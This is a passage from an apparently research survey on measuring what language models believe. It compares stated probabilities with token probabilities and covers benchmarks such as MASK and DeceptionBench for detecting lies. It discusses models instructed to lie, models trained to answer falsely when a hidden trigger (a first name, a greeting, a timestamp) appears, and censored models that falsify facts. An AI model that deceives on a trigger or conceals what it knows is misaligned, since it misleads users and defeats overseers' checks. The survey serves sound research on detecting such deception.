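Stated probabilities can also fail as a measure because a program can't extract a number from the reply. With one paraphrased prompt, Mistral 7B gave a usable number in 0.2% of its replies about film reviews, 0.6% about news and 4.6% about inference. On the other two benchmarks it stayed below 80%, the minimum Karmakar and Chatterjee required before including a result. With three other versions of the prompt, it passed that minimum in 12 of 15 cases. The failure therefore depended on the combination of model and wording, and an average over all prompts would have hidden it.

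Missing numbers can bias a measure of agreement if they are more common on certain questions. For example, a model might give a number when it is sure and write a paragraph of qualifications when it isn't. Agreement on the remaining questions would then be weak evidence about the uncertain beliefs, which are the most likely to cross a 50% cutoff. Researchers should report the share of usable replies for each model and prompt alongside the agreement. It also seems sensible to test the prompt on the closed model before validating it, since a wording that works on every open model may still fail on the closed one.

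### Agreement on single questions

The audit compares averages, so it doesn't show whether stated confidence ranks individual questions in the right order. Kumar, Morabito and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Under the Hood*, ran an early test of this on five sets of multiple-choice questions. They recorded the rescaled probability of the option the model chose. Then they showed the model the question, the options and the answer as if they were another model's work ("A language model was asked") and asked for one of six ratings, from "very certain" to "very uncertain", which they converted to numbers between 1 and 0.

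| Model | Spearman correlation, lowest to highest over five datasets |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.35 to 0.47 |
| text-davinci-003 | 0.25 to 0.40 |
| text-davinci-002 | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| GPT-3 | −0.04 to 0.01 |
| Zephyr 7B | −0.14 to 0.15 |
| Phi-2 | −0.05 to 0.07 |

Only Zephyr and Phi-2 are open-weight models, and their ratings barely correlated with their token probabilities. The others are OpenAI models that returned logprobs at the time. Their correlations rose as OpenAI added instruction tuning and then reinforcement learning from human feedback, but the models may also differ in other ways, so the cause is unclear. Kumar and colleagues describe all the correlations as statistically significant, including one of 0.00. That is hard to believe, because a correlation that small would need hundreds of thousands of questions to reach significance at their threshold.

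One of their examples shows that the two measures can measure different things. Asked "Where did you meet your best friend since Kindergarten?", GPT-4 chose "School" with a token probability of 0.99 but rated the answer only 0.20. Both numbers are reasonable, since "School" is clearly the best option but nobody can know where a stranger met their friend. In a multiple-choice question, the token probability measures how strongly the model prefers one option to the others, while the rating can also reflect doubt about whether any of them is right. A true-or-false statement with a clear meaning leaves less room for this difference.

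Newer tests on open models have also found weak agreement on single questions. The average correlation was 0.135 in the comparison of 30 models described earlier. In machine translation, Marashian and colleagues found correlations no higher than 0.18. They got the highest ones by asking for a number for each word. Asking for a number for each token gave correlations between −0.14 and 0.13.

These correlations probably understate how closely stated probabilities can match token probabilities, since coarse values and random variation between replies both lower a correlation. The scoring context may also explain some of the mismatch, because it strongly affected token scores in Kim and Kang's experiments. But the correlations are low across several tasks and formats, and nobody has shown that removing these problems would produce close agreement. A researcher who collects one stated probability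 per question from a small open model should expect to learn little from it about that model's token probability.

### Does a model report its own probabilities?

It is natural to read a model's stated 90% as a report of its own degree of belief. Linguists have tested a simpler version of this idea on models' knowledge of language, using direct and prompted measures like those in the previous section.

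*Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (Hu and Levy, 2023) compares direct and prompted tests of a model's predictions. A direct test measures the probabilities of "is" and "are" after "The keys to the cabinet". A prompted test quotes the same words, asks "What word is most likely to come next?" and measures the probabilities of "is" and "are" as answers. If a model could report its own predictions perfectly, both tests would give the same probabilities.

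They ran four experiments on three Flan-T5 models and three of OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models. The tasks were to predict the last word of a sentence, choose the more plausible of two last words (such as "arrow" or "interview" after "The archer released the"), judge whether a sentence is good English, and choose the better of two sentences. Reading token probabilities directly was nearly always at least as accurate as prompting. The two methods' results correlated strongly on some tasks that closely resembled next-word prediction, and the correlation tended to fall as the task or the prompt became less similar to it.

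Hu and Levy read token probabilities in both tests, so sampling noise and a preference for round numbers can't explain the mismatch. Asking a model about a sentence is a different task from having it predict the sentence's words. However, their models are old, their largest Flan-T5 has only 3 billion parameters, and they used three kinds of prompt, none with worked examples. They left out chat models because OpenAI didn't provide token probabilities for them.

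Song and colleagues followed this up by testing open-weight models of up to 405 billion parameters, using the test of self-knowledge described earlier. The models were accurate on grammar with both methods, but the methods agreed only weakly, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.25 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). The correlation between a model's prompted preferences and its own sentence probabilities never exceeded 0.25.

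The models showed no special knowledge of their own probabilities. After the regression accounted for similarity, the correlations were about 0.05 higher for pairs of different models, whether from the same family or unrelated, than for a model paired with itself. Pairs that differed only in their random starting point did not differ significantly from self-pairs.

The second experiment used next-word prediction, with 1,000 items from each of four kinds of text: Wikipedia, recent news, grammatical nonsense and random sequences of words. The last two have no right answer, so a model's two preferences can't agree merely because both are correct. If models had special access to their own predictions, it should have been easiest to detect there, but Song and colleagues again found no advantage, even when they looked only at the largest models.

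A stated probability may be a new judgment about the claim rather than a report of the probability the model gives to "True". It could then match the facts even where the token probability doesn't, which would make honest mistakes look like lies.

It is uncertain how far this applies to beliefs about facts. The probability of a sentence reflects how likely someone is to write it. People can't report that about their own speech either, but they can often say how sure they are of a fact. When a researcher asks a true-or-false question, the token probability and the stated probability both concern the same claim, so they could well agree better than the two measures in these experiments.

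There is also some evidence that models can learn to report on themselves. *Looking Inward* (2024) fine-tuned models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical prompts, such as the second character. These models predicted their own answers better than other models trained on the same facts. The advantage disappeared for some properties of long answers, and models had no advantage when predicting whether hints or follow-up questions would influence them. The training also didn't clearly improve performance on other tests of self-knowledge. Song and colleagues object that the study didn't fully control for similarity between models and that the ability appeared strongly only after special training. They also acknowledge that larger closed models might behave differently.

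### Evidence from inside the models

A stated number can agree only weakly with token probabilities without being arbitrary. In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) traced how Gemma 3 27B produces its confidence rating. They gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, then had it choose a confidence class. The model's internal state at the line break right after the answer already contained information about the rating it would write later.

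To test whether the model uses this information, they copied the internal state at the line break from one question to another. When the state came from a question with a low rating, the model lowered its rating of an answer it would otherwise have rated highly, although the text of the question and answer was unchanged. Copying in the other direction raised the rating. These changes were larger than those from copying between two questions with similar ratings, so the state carries something specific to confidence.

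Kumaran and colleagues also found that this state contains information beyond the token logprobs, since it explained a substantial part of the variation in stated confidence that the logprobs left unexplained. They found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a reasoning model. They interpret this as the model evaluating how well the answer fits the question. If so, the stated probability draws on an internal assessment that differs from the probability of the answer's tokens.

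Reasoning models provide another kind of contrary evidence. *Oops, Wait* (2026) scored each whole chain of reasoning by adding up the probabilities of tokens that tend to accompany correct answers and subtracting those of tokens that tend to accompany wrong ones. The score had a strong positive correlation with stated confidence in every model tested. This is encouraging for reasoning models, but it doesn't validate stated confidence against the usual reference, the probability of the answer, because the score uses the probabilities of words in the reasoning.

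Small models' stated confidence often fails to reflect what their internal states contain. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) cites work on instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters that, when simply asked for a percentage, stated near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time. These percentages were almost useless for telling right answers from wrong ones. On the same questions, simple classifiers trained on the models' internal states did better, with an AUROC of 0.6 to 0.8. Researchers can't use such classifiers on closed models, but they can use them on open ones to find out whether a text-only measure scores poorly because the model lacks the knowledge or because it reports that knowledge badly.

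*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tests whether token probability and stated confidence predict a model's behavior. Four models (GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model) answered 1,000 factual questions with four options each. The researchers recorded the token probability of each answer and, in a separate prompt, the stated confidence. They then presented the same questions with a fifth option, declining to answer. Both measures helped predict when each model would decline, and stated confidence added information beyond the token probability even though it was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. Results from a classifier trained on internal states indicated that each measure captures only part of what the model represents about its confidence.

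Even two useful measures will agree only moderately if both are imperfect readings of the same underlying confidence. Suppose each has a correlation of 0.65 with that confidence and their errors are independent. Their correlation with each other would be 0.65 × 0.65 ≈ 0.42, about what Kumar and colleagues found for GPT-4. Under the same assumptions, a correlation near zero would mean that at least one measure is nearly useless. For the small open models, that measure is probably the stated probability, since nearly identical high numbers for every question can't be used to tell which statements a model believes more.

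## Does the agreement hold when a model has been told or trained to answer falsely?

Researchers have mostly compared text-only measures with token probabilities on neutral questions, where a model has no reason to answer falsely. Studies of lying apply these measures to models that do have a reason. Whatever makes a model lie may also change what it reports about its beliefs, so agreement on neutral questions is weak evidence that the text-only measures and token probabilities will agree when a model is lying.

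### Two measures can agree on a lie

Token probabilities describe what the model will write, so an instruction to lie can raise both the token probability of a false answer and the probability the model states for it. The model that gives the Great Wall claim a probability of 0.03 when asked neutrally might put 0.97 on "True" and write "95%" when told to promote tourism. The two measures would agree, but neither would reflect its belief.

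The measures can also disagree. In *Confidently Deceptive*, Asad, Obadinma and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-32B 100 scenarios with two options each, once with a neutral prompt and once with an instruction to answer incorrectly. The instruction lowered the model's average stated belief in its own answer by 0.81, but the average probability of the tokens it generated rose slightly, from 0.63 to 0.67. That average covers the whole response, including the reasoning, so it is only a crude measure of confidence in the answer. Still, the model's responses were clearly no less probable when it rated its answers as false.

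Measuring belief in a new conversation with a neutral prompt removes any instruction to answer falsely, but it can't remove the effects of training. Instruction and training therefore need separate tests.

### Belief under neutral prompts

*The MASK Benchmark* applies this remedy to more than 1,500 examples, each about a proposition with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues first give the model a "pressure prompt", which creates an incentive to answer falsely without telling the model to lie. They then ask about the proposition three times in neutral prompts. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details.

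A second language model converts each reply into a value for the proposition, such as "above 5%", and a program compares the values. If the statement made under pressure differs from the neutral belief, it counts as a lie. If the neutral replies are inconsistent or show no knowledge, the model has "no belief" and the statement can't count as a lie. In one of the six types of example, the prompt supplies the relevant facts, so the researchers skip the belief questions and assume the model believes those facts.

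The pressure prompts must not change what the model believes. A prompt that claims "new evidence" for a false statement might persuade the model, which would then be mistaken when it repeated the statement. The neutral questions wouldn't detect this change because they are asked in a new conversation, where the model doesn't see the supposed evidence. Ren and colleagues therefore left out such prompts.

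The whole procedure, including the belief questions, uses only text. To check it, the researchers labelled 150 examples by hand at each step that used the second model. The verdicts based on these labels matched the automatic ones 86.4% of the time. This tests whether the second model interprets the replies correctly, but not whether the replies reflect what the first model believes.

The other check comes closer. After GPT-4o had responded to the pressure prompts, Ren and colleagues took it out of its assigned role and asked whether its response had been true. Its answers matched the benchmark's verdicts in 83.6% of the cases classed as clearly honest or as lies. But GPT-4o lied in 44.5% of all examples and was honest in 21.8%, so a model that always admitted to lying would have matched about 67% of the verdicts in those clear cases. The check supports the method, but less strongly than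 83.6% suggests, and it covers only one model. Neither check used token probabilities.

The "no belief" rule also affects comparisons between models. Larger models pass the consistency checks more often, so more of their answers can be counted as lies. Across 27 models, those trained with more computation had lower honesty scores, with a rank correlation of −0.60. The correlation weakened when Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief. It disappeared on a stricter score, which counts a lie if the model lies in any of ten runs.

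### The same answer in a fresh context

Asad and colleagues tested more directly whether a belief report stays the same when an instruction is removed. They gave Qwen3-32B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-20B, all open-weight models, questions from three benchmarks: MASK, DeceptionBench and ThoughtCrime. Some prompts were neutral, some asked for a correct answer delivered persuasively, and others asked for an incorrect answer. In the same response, the model rated how likely its answer was to be correct, choosing from ten phrases that ranged from "almost certainly incorrect" (scored as 0.05) to "almost certainly correct" (0.95).

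GPT-5-Nano then labelled each response as deceptive or not, based on the question, the correct answer and the tested model's reasoning and response. Its labels matched human labels fairly well, but three other language models agreed with them on only 70% to 82% of a sample of 600 responses.

Finally, the researchers showed each model its own answer in a fresh context containing only the question and that answer. They collected a second rating on the same scale and, separately, P(True), the rescaled probability that the model calls the answer correct. These are the averages for the MASK questions.

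| Model | Prompt and type of answer | Stated belief, original context | Stated belief, fresh context | P(True), fresh context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Neutral, not deceptive | 0.699 | 0.770 | 0.815 |
| Qwen3-32B | Neutral, deceptive | 0.248 | 0.160 | 0.231 |
| Qwen3-32B | Told to answer falsely but seem honest, deceptive | 0.075 | 0.201 | 0.215 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Neutral, not deceptive | 0.752 | 0.780 | 0.896 |
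| GLM-4.7-Flash | Neutral, deceptive | 0.230 | 0.285 | 0.779 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | Told to answer falsely but seem honest, deceptive | 0.082 | 0.166 | 0.687 |

For Qwen, the two fresh measures agreed well on average. Across all three benchmarks, they differed by at most about 0.10 in any group of answers, and both were below 0.5 for the deceptive answers.

For GLM, P(True) and stated belief disagree about whether the model believes its own false answers. In every group of deceptive answers, P(True) averaged at least 0.56 and was at least 0.33 higher than stated belief. A researcher who validated stated belief only on GLM's non-deceptive answers to these questions would have found an average difference of 0.12, but the difference was 0.52 on the answers it gave when told to lie. Lying may not be the cause, since GLM might give a high P(True) to any false answer it is shown. A researcher could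 test this by having GLM rate false answers that someone else wrote.

Asad and colleagues conclude that P(True) is an unreliable measure for GLM. That seems right for its absolute values, but it can still help rank answers. On ThoughtCrime, with all the prompts pooled, P(True) separated deceptive answers from the rest as well as the original stated belief did (AUROC 0.98 for both). On MASK, under the prompts that didn't ask for falsehoods, it did much worse than the stated belief (0.64 against 0.83). Part of the mismatch may arise because the prompt for the stated rating asked for one to three sentences of reasoning first, while the researchers read P(True) with reasoning turned off.

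GPT-OSS-20B had no usable P(True) because its chat format left almost no probability on "True" or "False" at the point where the researchers measured it. Its stated belief in the false answers it had been told to give stayed low in the fresh context, at 0.05 to 0.18, but there was no P(True) to compare this with.

### What the instruction does to the report

In the original context, the models' belief in the false answers they had been told to give averaged only 0.05 to 0.12. These low scores partly reflect the instruction to answer falsely, rather than accurate reports of what the models believe. On DeceptionBench and MASK, belief rose by 0.06 to 0.16 in the fresh context for nearly every combination of model and prompt.

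The echo was much stronger for answers that GPT-5-Nano did not classify as deceptive, such as refusals. When Qwen had been told to answer falsely but gave an answer of this kind, its average belief was between 0.06 and 0.57, depending on the benchmark and prompt. In the fresh context, it was between 0.47 and 0.94. A researcher using the original ratings would often have concluded that Qwen disbelieved answers it actually found plausible.

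The direction of the error depends on the instruction. A model told to be wrong tends to rate its answer as wrong, which can make an honest answer look like a lie. A model told to promote a claim may rate it as true, which would hide a lie.

The wording of the question matters too. Asad and colleagues also asked how firmly the model could defend its answer if challenged. When they told Qwen to answer the ThoughtCrime questions falsely and with maximum certainty, its deceptive answers averaged 0.85 on this scale and 0.05 on the correctness scale. "How confident are you?" could mean either, so a study of lying should ask explicitly how likely the claim is to be true.

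Even that question doesn't suit every answer. In one DeceptionBench scenario, Qwen had to write an advertisement that would make a counterfeit luxury product seem authentic. It recommended describing the product's look without naming a brand, and rated this recommendation "almost certainly incorrect". A recommendation isn't a factual claim, so it is unclear what Qwen was rating. The MASK results are the most relevant to measuring belief, because the questions in MASK concern factual propositions.

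### Models trained to answer falsely

Starting a fresh conversation doesn't undo a model's training. Asad and colleagues also used published versions of several open-weight models that had learned to answer yes-or-no questions falsely when the prompt contained an irrelevant trigger, such as a woman's first name, an informal greeting or a morning timestamp. They analysed six combinations of model and trigger in which the training had worked well enough. Without the trigger, these models answered at least 94% of questions correctly.

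With the trigger present, the models' average belief in their false answers ranged from 0.45 to 0.87, far above the 0.05 to 0.12 found with explicit instructions. The highest value came from Qwen 2.5 72B with the name trigger. Its stated belief barely distinguished its false answers from its correct ones (AUROC 0.53), and the average probability of its generated tokens did no better (AUROC 0.45). In the other five combinations of model and trigger, stated belief still helped distinguish them (AUROC 0.62 to 0.85).

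Asad and colleagues suggest that such a model behaves as though it believes the false answer. Alternatively, the trigger may change both the answer and the rating, since it was still in the prompt when the model gave the rating. Without the trigger, the model would usually answer a neutral question correctly, and a procedure like MASK's would then count the triggered answer as a lie. But a researcher who doesn't know the trigger might include it by accident, since a greeting or a timestamp would look neutral.

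Training a model to answer falsely may also change what it believes. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) presents new evidence for an earlier concern that models trained to lie may not hold the beliefs they are supposed to be lying about. If such a model believes the false answer, a measure that attributes that belief to it is correct, and a researcher would be wrong to count the result as a failure. Researchers therefore have to verify what the model believes before using it to test the measure.

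Results from instructed lying may not carry over to models trained to answer falsely. According to Asad and colleagues, *Did you lie?* reports that lie detectors based on token probabilities or internal states performed substantially worse when the lies came from training instead of a prompt.

### Models trained to suppress facts

Some developers train their models to avoid or falsify certain facts, and even a neutral question about those facts can produce a false answer. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies open-weight models from Chinese developers, which often refuse to answer or give false answers about subjects such as the 1989 Tiananmen Square protests. The models sometimes answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts. Because the facts are public, the researchers could check every answer.

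They generated 960 questions on 12 topics and chose 90 test questions from those that Qwen3-32B answered least accurately. Using GPT-4.1 mini, which isn't censored on these topics, they collected over 1,500 facts that the answers could contain, and had another model verify them. They asked each question ten times, and a grader recorded whether each answer mentioned a fact, contradicted it or left it out. They counted a fact as recovered if the model mentioned it more often than it contradicted it across the ten answers.

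| Model | Recovered, one answer | Recovered, ten answers | Contradicted, ten answers | Never mentioned, ten answers | Recovered, ten answers, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 44.9% | 68.8% | 22.2% | 9.0% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 14.1% | 26.5% | 43.8% | 29.8% | 73.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 14.8% | 26.1% | 24.8% | 49.1% | 92.0% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 24.5% | 41.3% | 30.8% | 27.9% | 91.7% |
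| Qwen3.5-397B | 25.4% | 39.5% | 32.2% | 28.3% | 80.5% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.8% | 0.8% | 1.4% | not applicable |

The last column gives the result of the most effective of several methods for drawing out suppressed knowledge. None of these methods supplied information about the censored topics, so the additional facts must have come from the models. Plain questioning recovered at most half as much as the best method for four of the five censored models, and less than a third as much for DeepSeek-R1.

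Repeating a neutral question therefore isn't a safe way to find out what these models believe. If a model answers the neutral question falsely most of the time, the researcher will record the falsehood as its belief. When the model later repeats the falsehood under pressure, it will match the recorded belief and look like an honest mistake. If the neutral answers are mixed, they may fail the consistency check, and the researcher will record that the model has no belief. In both cases, the measured lie rate will be too low.

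Token probabilities under the same neutral prompt would probably have the same fault, since they determine how often the model gives each answer. Sampled answers and token probabilities could agree closely on these questions and both reflect the censorship.

The figures may exaggerate the problem for true-or-false statements, because the questions were open-ended and a model can leave out a fact without denying it. Even GPT-4.1 mini mentioned only 82% of the facts in a single answer. The contradicted facts are therefore better evidence of a false report than the omitted ones.

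Showing the models their own answers worked much better. Casademunt and colleagues had the two smaller Qwen models judge whether their earlier responses were accurate, either as if another model had written them or in a follow-up question in the same conversation. They left out responses that were hard to classify as truthful or untruthful. Balanced accuracy averages the share of untruthful responses the model flagged and the share of truthful ones it didn't flag, so guessing gives 50%.

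| Judge and presentation | Untruthful responses flagged | Truthful responses flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, as another model's response | 80.9% | 8.3% | 86.3% |
| Qwen3-32B, follow-up question | 77.6% | 27.0% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, as another model's response | 95.5% | 29.0% | 83.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, follow-up question | 20.5% | 51.6% | 34.4% |

GPT-4.1 mini scored 91.8% on the larger model's responses and 96.3% on the smaller model's. The smaller model contradicted more facts than it recovered when asked directly, and it did worse than chance on the follow-up question. Yet it flagged nearly all of its untruthful responses when they seemed to come from another model. How a researcher presents an answer can therefore matter more than whether the measure uses text or tokens.

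The models may not always have recognized which claims were false. A censored answer often sounds like an official statement, and a model could learn to treat that tone as a sign of falsehood without identifying the false claims. A stricter test would use true and false statements written in the same style.

### Validation has to include lies

Neutral questions can't be used to estimate the sensitivity that the lie-rate correction needs, because they produce no lies to flag. It is also risky to assume that a measure's error on neutral questions stays the same under pressure. In a constructed example, a model's belief in a false claim is 0.20, and a text-only measure gives that value under a neutral prompt. If pressure to make the claim raises the measure by 1.5 in log-odds, the score becomes 0.53 and the researcher misses the lie.

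A better validation gives the open-weight models the same statements under a neutral prompt, under an instruction to answer falsely, and under an incentive to answer falsely without an instruction. The researcher takes the text-only score as in the planned study, whether that is in the same conversation or a new one. The reference has to come from a neutral prompt in every condition, because a token probability read under the instruction measures compliance with it. The researcher should report sensitivity separately for each condition, since an average could hide the fact that a measure works only on instructed lies.

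Models trained to answer falsely need a different reference. If the false answers come from additional training on an open-weight model, the researcher can use the original model's token probabilities as a first estimate of what the trained model believes. This estimate fails if the training changed the belief as well as the answers, so the researcher also needs to check, for example, whether the trained model still relies on the true fact in related tasks. Censorship by the developer is harder to test this way because an uncensored version of the same model may not exist.

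### What such models can show about a closed one

Models known to give false answers are most useful for finding where text-only measures fail. If repeated neutral questions miss facts that DeepSeek-R1 can be shown to know, then a consistent answer from a closed model doesn't prove that the model believes it. Testing measures on these models can also help a researcher choose between them, for example by favoring a rating in a new conversation over a follow-up question in the old one.

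Success on a censored open-weight model is weaker evidence about closed models. Casademunt and colleagues note that their methods may work because the censorship training is fairly weak. They also favored questions that Qwen3-32B sometimes answered truthfully over ones it always refused. A closed model with more thorough training could answer falsely every time and also rate those answers as true.

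The researchers also knew which topics to examine and could look up the facts. With a closed model, a researcher may not know which topics its training affected, and can't check some of its beliefs, such as those about its own instructions, against a public record. The share of facts that the Chinese models suppressed can't serve as an estimate of the share a closed model suppresses, because it depends on the developer's aims and on how the researchers selected the questions.

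One proposed way to verify a belief is to read the model's reasoning, but *Did you lie?* notes that this is inadequate when the reasoning isn't transparent. For a closed model that hides its reasoning, the evidence has to come from the final text. If the model makes a false claim and then rates the same claim as false in a new conversation, that is some evidence that it knew the claim was false when it made it. If it rates the claim as true, it may be honestly mistaken, or its training may have changed both answers.

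## Which differences in training can change the agreement?

Agreement compares two numbers from the same model, so it changes whenever training changes one but not the other. A correction map could therefore fail on a closed model even if that model had learned exactly the same facts as the open models. Researchers can study this on open-weight models whose developers publish a copy, or *checkpoint*, after each stage of training. After pretraining, the usual stages are supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO), and reinforcement learning (RL). SFT trains the model to imitate example answers, DPO uses pairs of a preferred and a rejected answer, and RL often rewards answers that a program can verify.

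### Sharper token probabilities

Next-word prediction and RL push token probabilities towards different values. Suppose "True" is the right answer to 70% of the questions in a set that a model can't tell apart, and let p be the probability the model gives to "True". Next-word prediction on the right answers minimizes the average loss, −0.7 log p − 0.3 log(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.7. If RL gives a reward of 1 for each right answer and 0 otherwise, the expected reward is 0.7p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.4p, which is highest at p = 1. The model then learns to say "True" every time, although it will be wrong in 30% of cases.

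*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) develops a general theory that predicts a model's sampled answers will be calibrated after next-word prediction or SFT, provided the model can anticipate from the question alone how its answers will be distributed. The theory makes no such prediction for RL. The results in *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) fit this theory. With identical training data, SFT gave Qwen3-4B well-calibrated confidence, while DPO and RL made calibration worse.

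Suppose post-training sharpens a model's token probabilities by multiplying all their log-odds by three, but doesn't affect the probabilities the model states. A token reading of 0.84 becomes 0.993, so a stated 90% that was 0.5 too high in log-odds is now 2.8 too low. The rank correlation stays the same because the statements are still in the same order, but a map fitted between the two measures before the change is now badly wrong. Sampled answers would follow the token probabilities but reveal less, since 20 samples would all be "True" 87% of the time.

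The Gemma 4 31B model described earlier, which gives its most likely opening token a probability of 0.995, is a real example of sharpening. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* compares it with its base version on school mathematics problems. The base model spread its probability more widely over opening tokens, and its accuracy fell from 70.0% when forced to start with its most likely token to 55.3% with its twentieth most likely. The tuned model's accuracy barely changed, from 96.7% to 96.6%, so the high probability it gave one opening was almost no guide to whether the answer would be right. The tuned model solved nearly every problem, which left little room for a difference to show, but Qwen3.6-27B was similar, with a probability of 0.974 on its most likely token and a drop in accuracy of only 6.3 points.

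The Gemma comparison can't show which training stage caused the change. RL probably contributes, because the probability of the top opening token rose steadily as the researchers trained Qwen 2.5 7B with RL. Their form of RL gives every token in a successful response the same credit, and the opening word the model already prefers appears in the most responses.

Sharpening doesn't remove all the information from token probabilities. *When are likely answers right?* (Zenn and Geiping, 2026) compared the probability of whole responses with their correctness on six benchmarks, in base and post-trained Qwen and Olmo 3 models. In post-trained models, higher-probability responses within a benchmark were mostly more likely to be correct. The correlation was less consistent in base models, and often strongly negative on a test of following instructions.

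This need not contradict the usual view that base models are better calibrated, because a correlation measures order, and a model can order its answers well while being far too confident in all of them. The correlation also tended to be higher where accuracy was higher, which may favor the post-trained models. Zenn and Geiping computed it after averaging responses in ten groups, so it can be strong even when probability is not very informative about a single response. Among 32 responses to the *same* question, the average correlation was about zero on every benchmark except one in mathematics. The probability of a long response is therefore a poor way to tell which of several answers a model believes.

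Training data also affects how much a model's answers narrow. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows three versions of Olmo 3 through SFT, DPO and RL. When the SFT data came from only two teacher models, most of the variety disappeared during SFT. With broader data, the sharpest drop came during DPO. On some tasks nearly all the lost variety was in wrong answers, while on others the model lost variety among its correct answers.

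Post-training may also affect measures that use several wordings. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) divides the variation in a model's answers into differences between paraphrases of a question and differences between repeated answers to one paraphrase. The share due to paraphrasing was consistently larger for Llama 2's chat model than for its base version. The paper concludes that the chat model is more sensitive to wording, but the share would also rise if repeated answers to one paraphrase had become more alike. Either way, 20 identical answers to one paraphrase are weaker evidence of a stable belief in the chat model than in the base model.

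### Stated probabilities after human feedback

If post-training distorts token probabilities, stated probabilities might be the better guide. In *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023), Tian, Mitchell and colleagues found that stated probabilities were better calibrated than token-based ones in models trained on human feedback.

Later results are mixed. Karmakar and Chatterjee found token probability to be better on difficult questions with small instruction-tuned models, and Kim and Kang could often reverse which measure did better by changing the scoring context. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, again found stated confidence to be better. In three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, its calibration error on competition mathematics was 15 to 36 percentage points, compared with 68 to 75 points for the token probability of the answer.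 These were apparently base models, so human feedback can't be the only reason for such a result.

*Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) still describes harm from post-training as the general pattern, including in models whose accuracy improved. Some of the harm may come from the chat format. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues point out that earlier studies tested instruction-tuned models only in that format, so those studies couldn't separate the effect of the format from that of the tuning. The 2023 finding is best read as a result about certain models and prompts, and a researcher can't use it to predict which measure will be better on a new closed model.

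### Training on confidence reports

RL that rewards only correct answers puts no direct pressure on stated confidence. As *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) notes, a wrong answer earns the same reward whether the model is confident in it or not. A developer can change this by adding the stated confidence c to the reward. One method uses

R = z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is correct and 0 otherwise. If an answer has probability p of being correct, the expected penalty is (c − p)² + p(1 − p), which is smallest when the model states c = p.

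Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested this method on Qwen3-8B in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*. They also tried fine-tuning on confidence targets, either alone or before RL. All training used mathematics problems. The table gives accuracy in percent and the calibration error of stated confidence in percentage points, averaged over eight mathematics benchmarks and eight general ones.

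| Additional training | Accuracy, mathematics | Calibration error, mathematics | Accuracy, general | Calibration error, general |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.3 | 34.4 | 45.4 | 46.9 |
| RL on correctness | 64.2 | 31.5 | 43.9 | 51.5 |
| Fine-tuning on confidence targets | 58.5 | 14.2 | 46.4 | 25.5 |
| RL on correctness and confidence | 65.3 | 14.5 | 44.0 | 31.2 |
| Fine-tuning, then RL on both | 67.2 | 8.6 | 45.7 | 18.2 |

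Fine-tuning on confidence targets barely changed accuracy but cut the calibration error by more than half on mathematics, so almost all of the improvement must come from changes in the stated probabilities. A correction map fitted on models without this training would correct those probabilities a second time. For example, a map that lowers every stated probability by 0.8 in log-odds turns a stated 90% into about 80%, which introduces an error if the provider has already trained the model to be right 90% of the time when it says 90%.

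Training also affects how many different confidence values a model uses. Before RL, Qwen3-8B and two other models stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of responses. RL on correctness and confidence didn't fix this, because a model learns only from the values it produces, and one that almost never writes "40%" is rarely rewarded for it, even where "40%" would have earned more. After this RL, three values made up 68% of the confidence reports on mathematics, compared with 21% when fine-tuning on a balanced range of targets came first. Two closed models could therefore differ greatly in how well their stated probabilities distinguish between statements, even if both providers rewarded calibration.

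Wang and colleagues also compared three ways to estimate confidence in the RL-trained model. On mathematics, the calibration error was 14.5 points for stated confidence, 15.0 for what they call token probability and 17.6 for self-consistency. When fine-tuning came before RL, all three errors fell to between 8.6 and 10.1 points. Their token measure averages over the possible first digits of the stated confidence, and their self-consistency measure averages the stated confidence of the sampled responses that gave the most common answer. None of the three uses the probability of the answer itself, so the comparison doesn't test agreement with the reference reading. The similar errors do suggest that using one stated number instead of the distribution it came from loses little.

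Better calibration can even make agreement worse. In the fine-tuning stage, the confidence target for each response was

c* = 0.5q + 0.5z

where q is the share of the model's 50 sampled answers to that question that were correct. Suppose a developer applied this rule to the Great Wall question and the model answered "True" in 40 of 50 runs. Only 10 answers are correct, so q is 0.2, and the target for each "True" is 0.1. The model would learn to state 10% confidence in an answer it gives 80% of the time. A researcher who used the stated number as the measure of belief would then mistake an honest error for a lie.

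How far this would happen in practice depends on whether the model can recognize questions it tends to get wrong. After the fine-tuning, its calibration error on general questions was still 25.5 points, so it had only partly learned to recognize them. If a model can reliably tell that its usual answer is doubtful, the stated 10% is arguably closer to its belief than the 80%.

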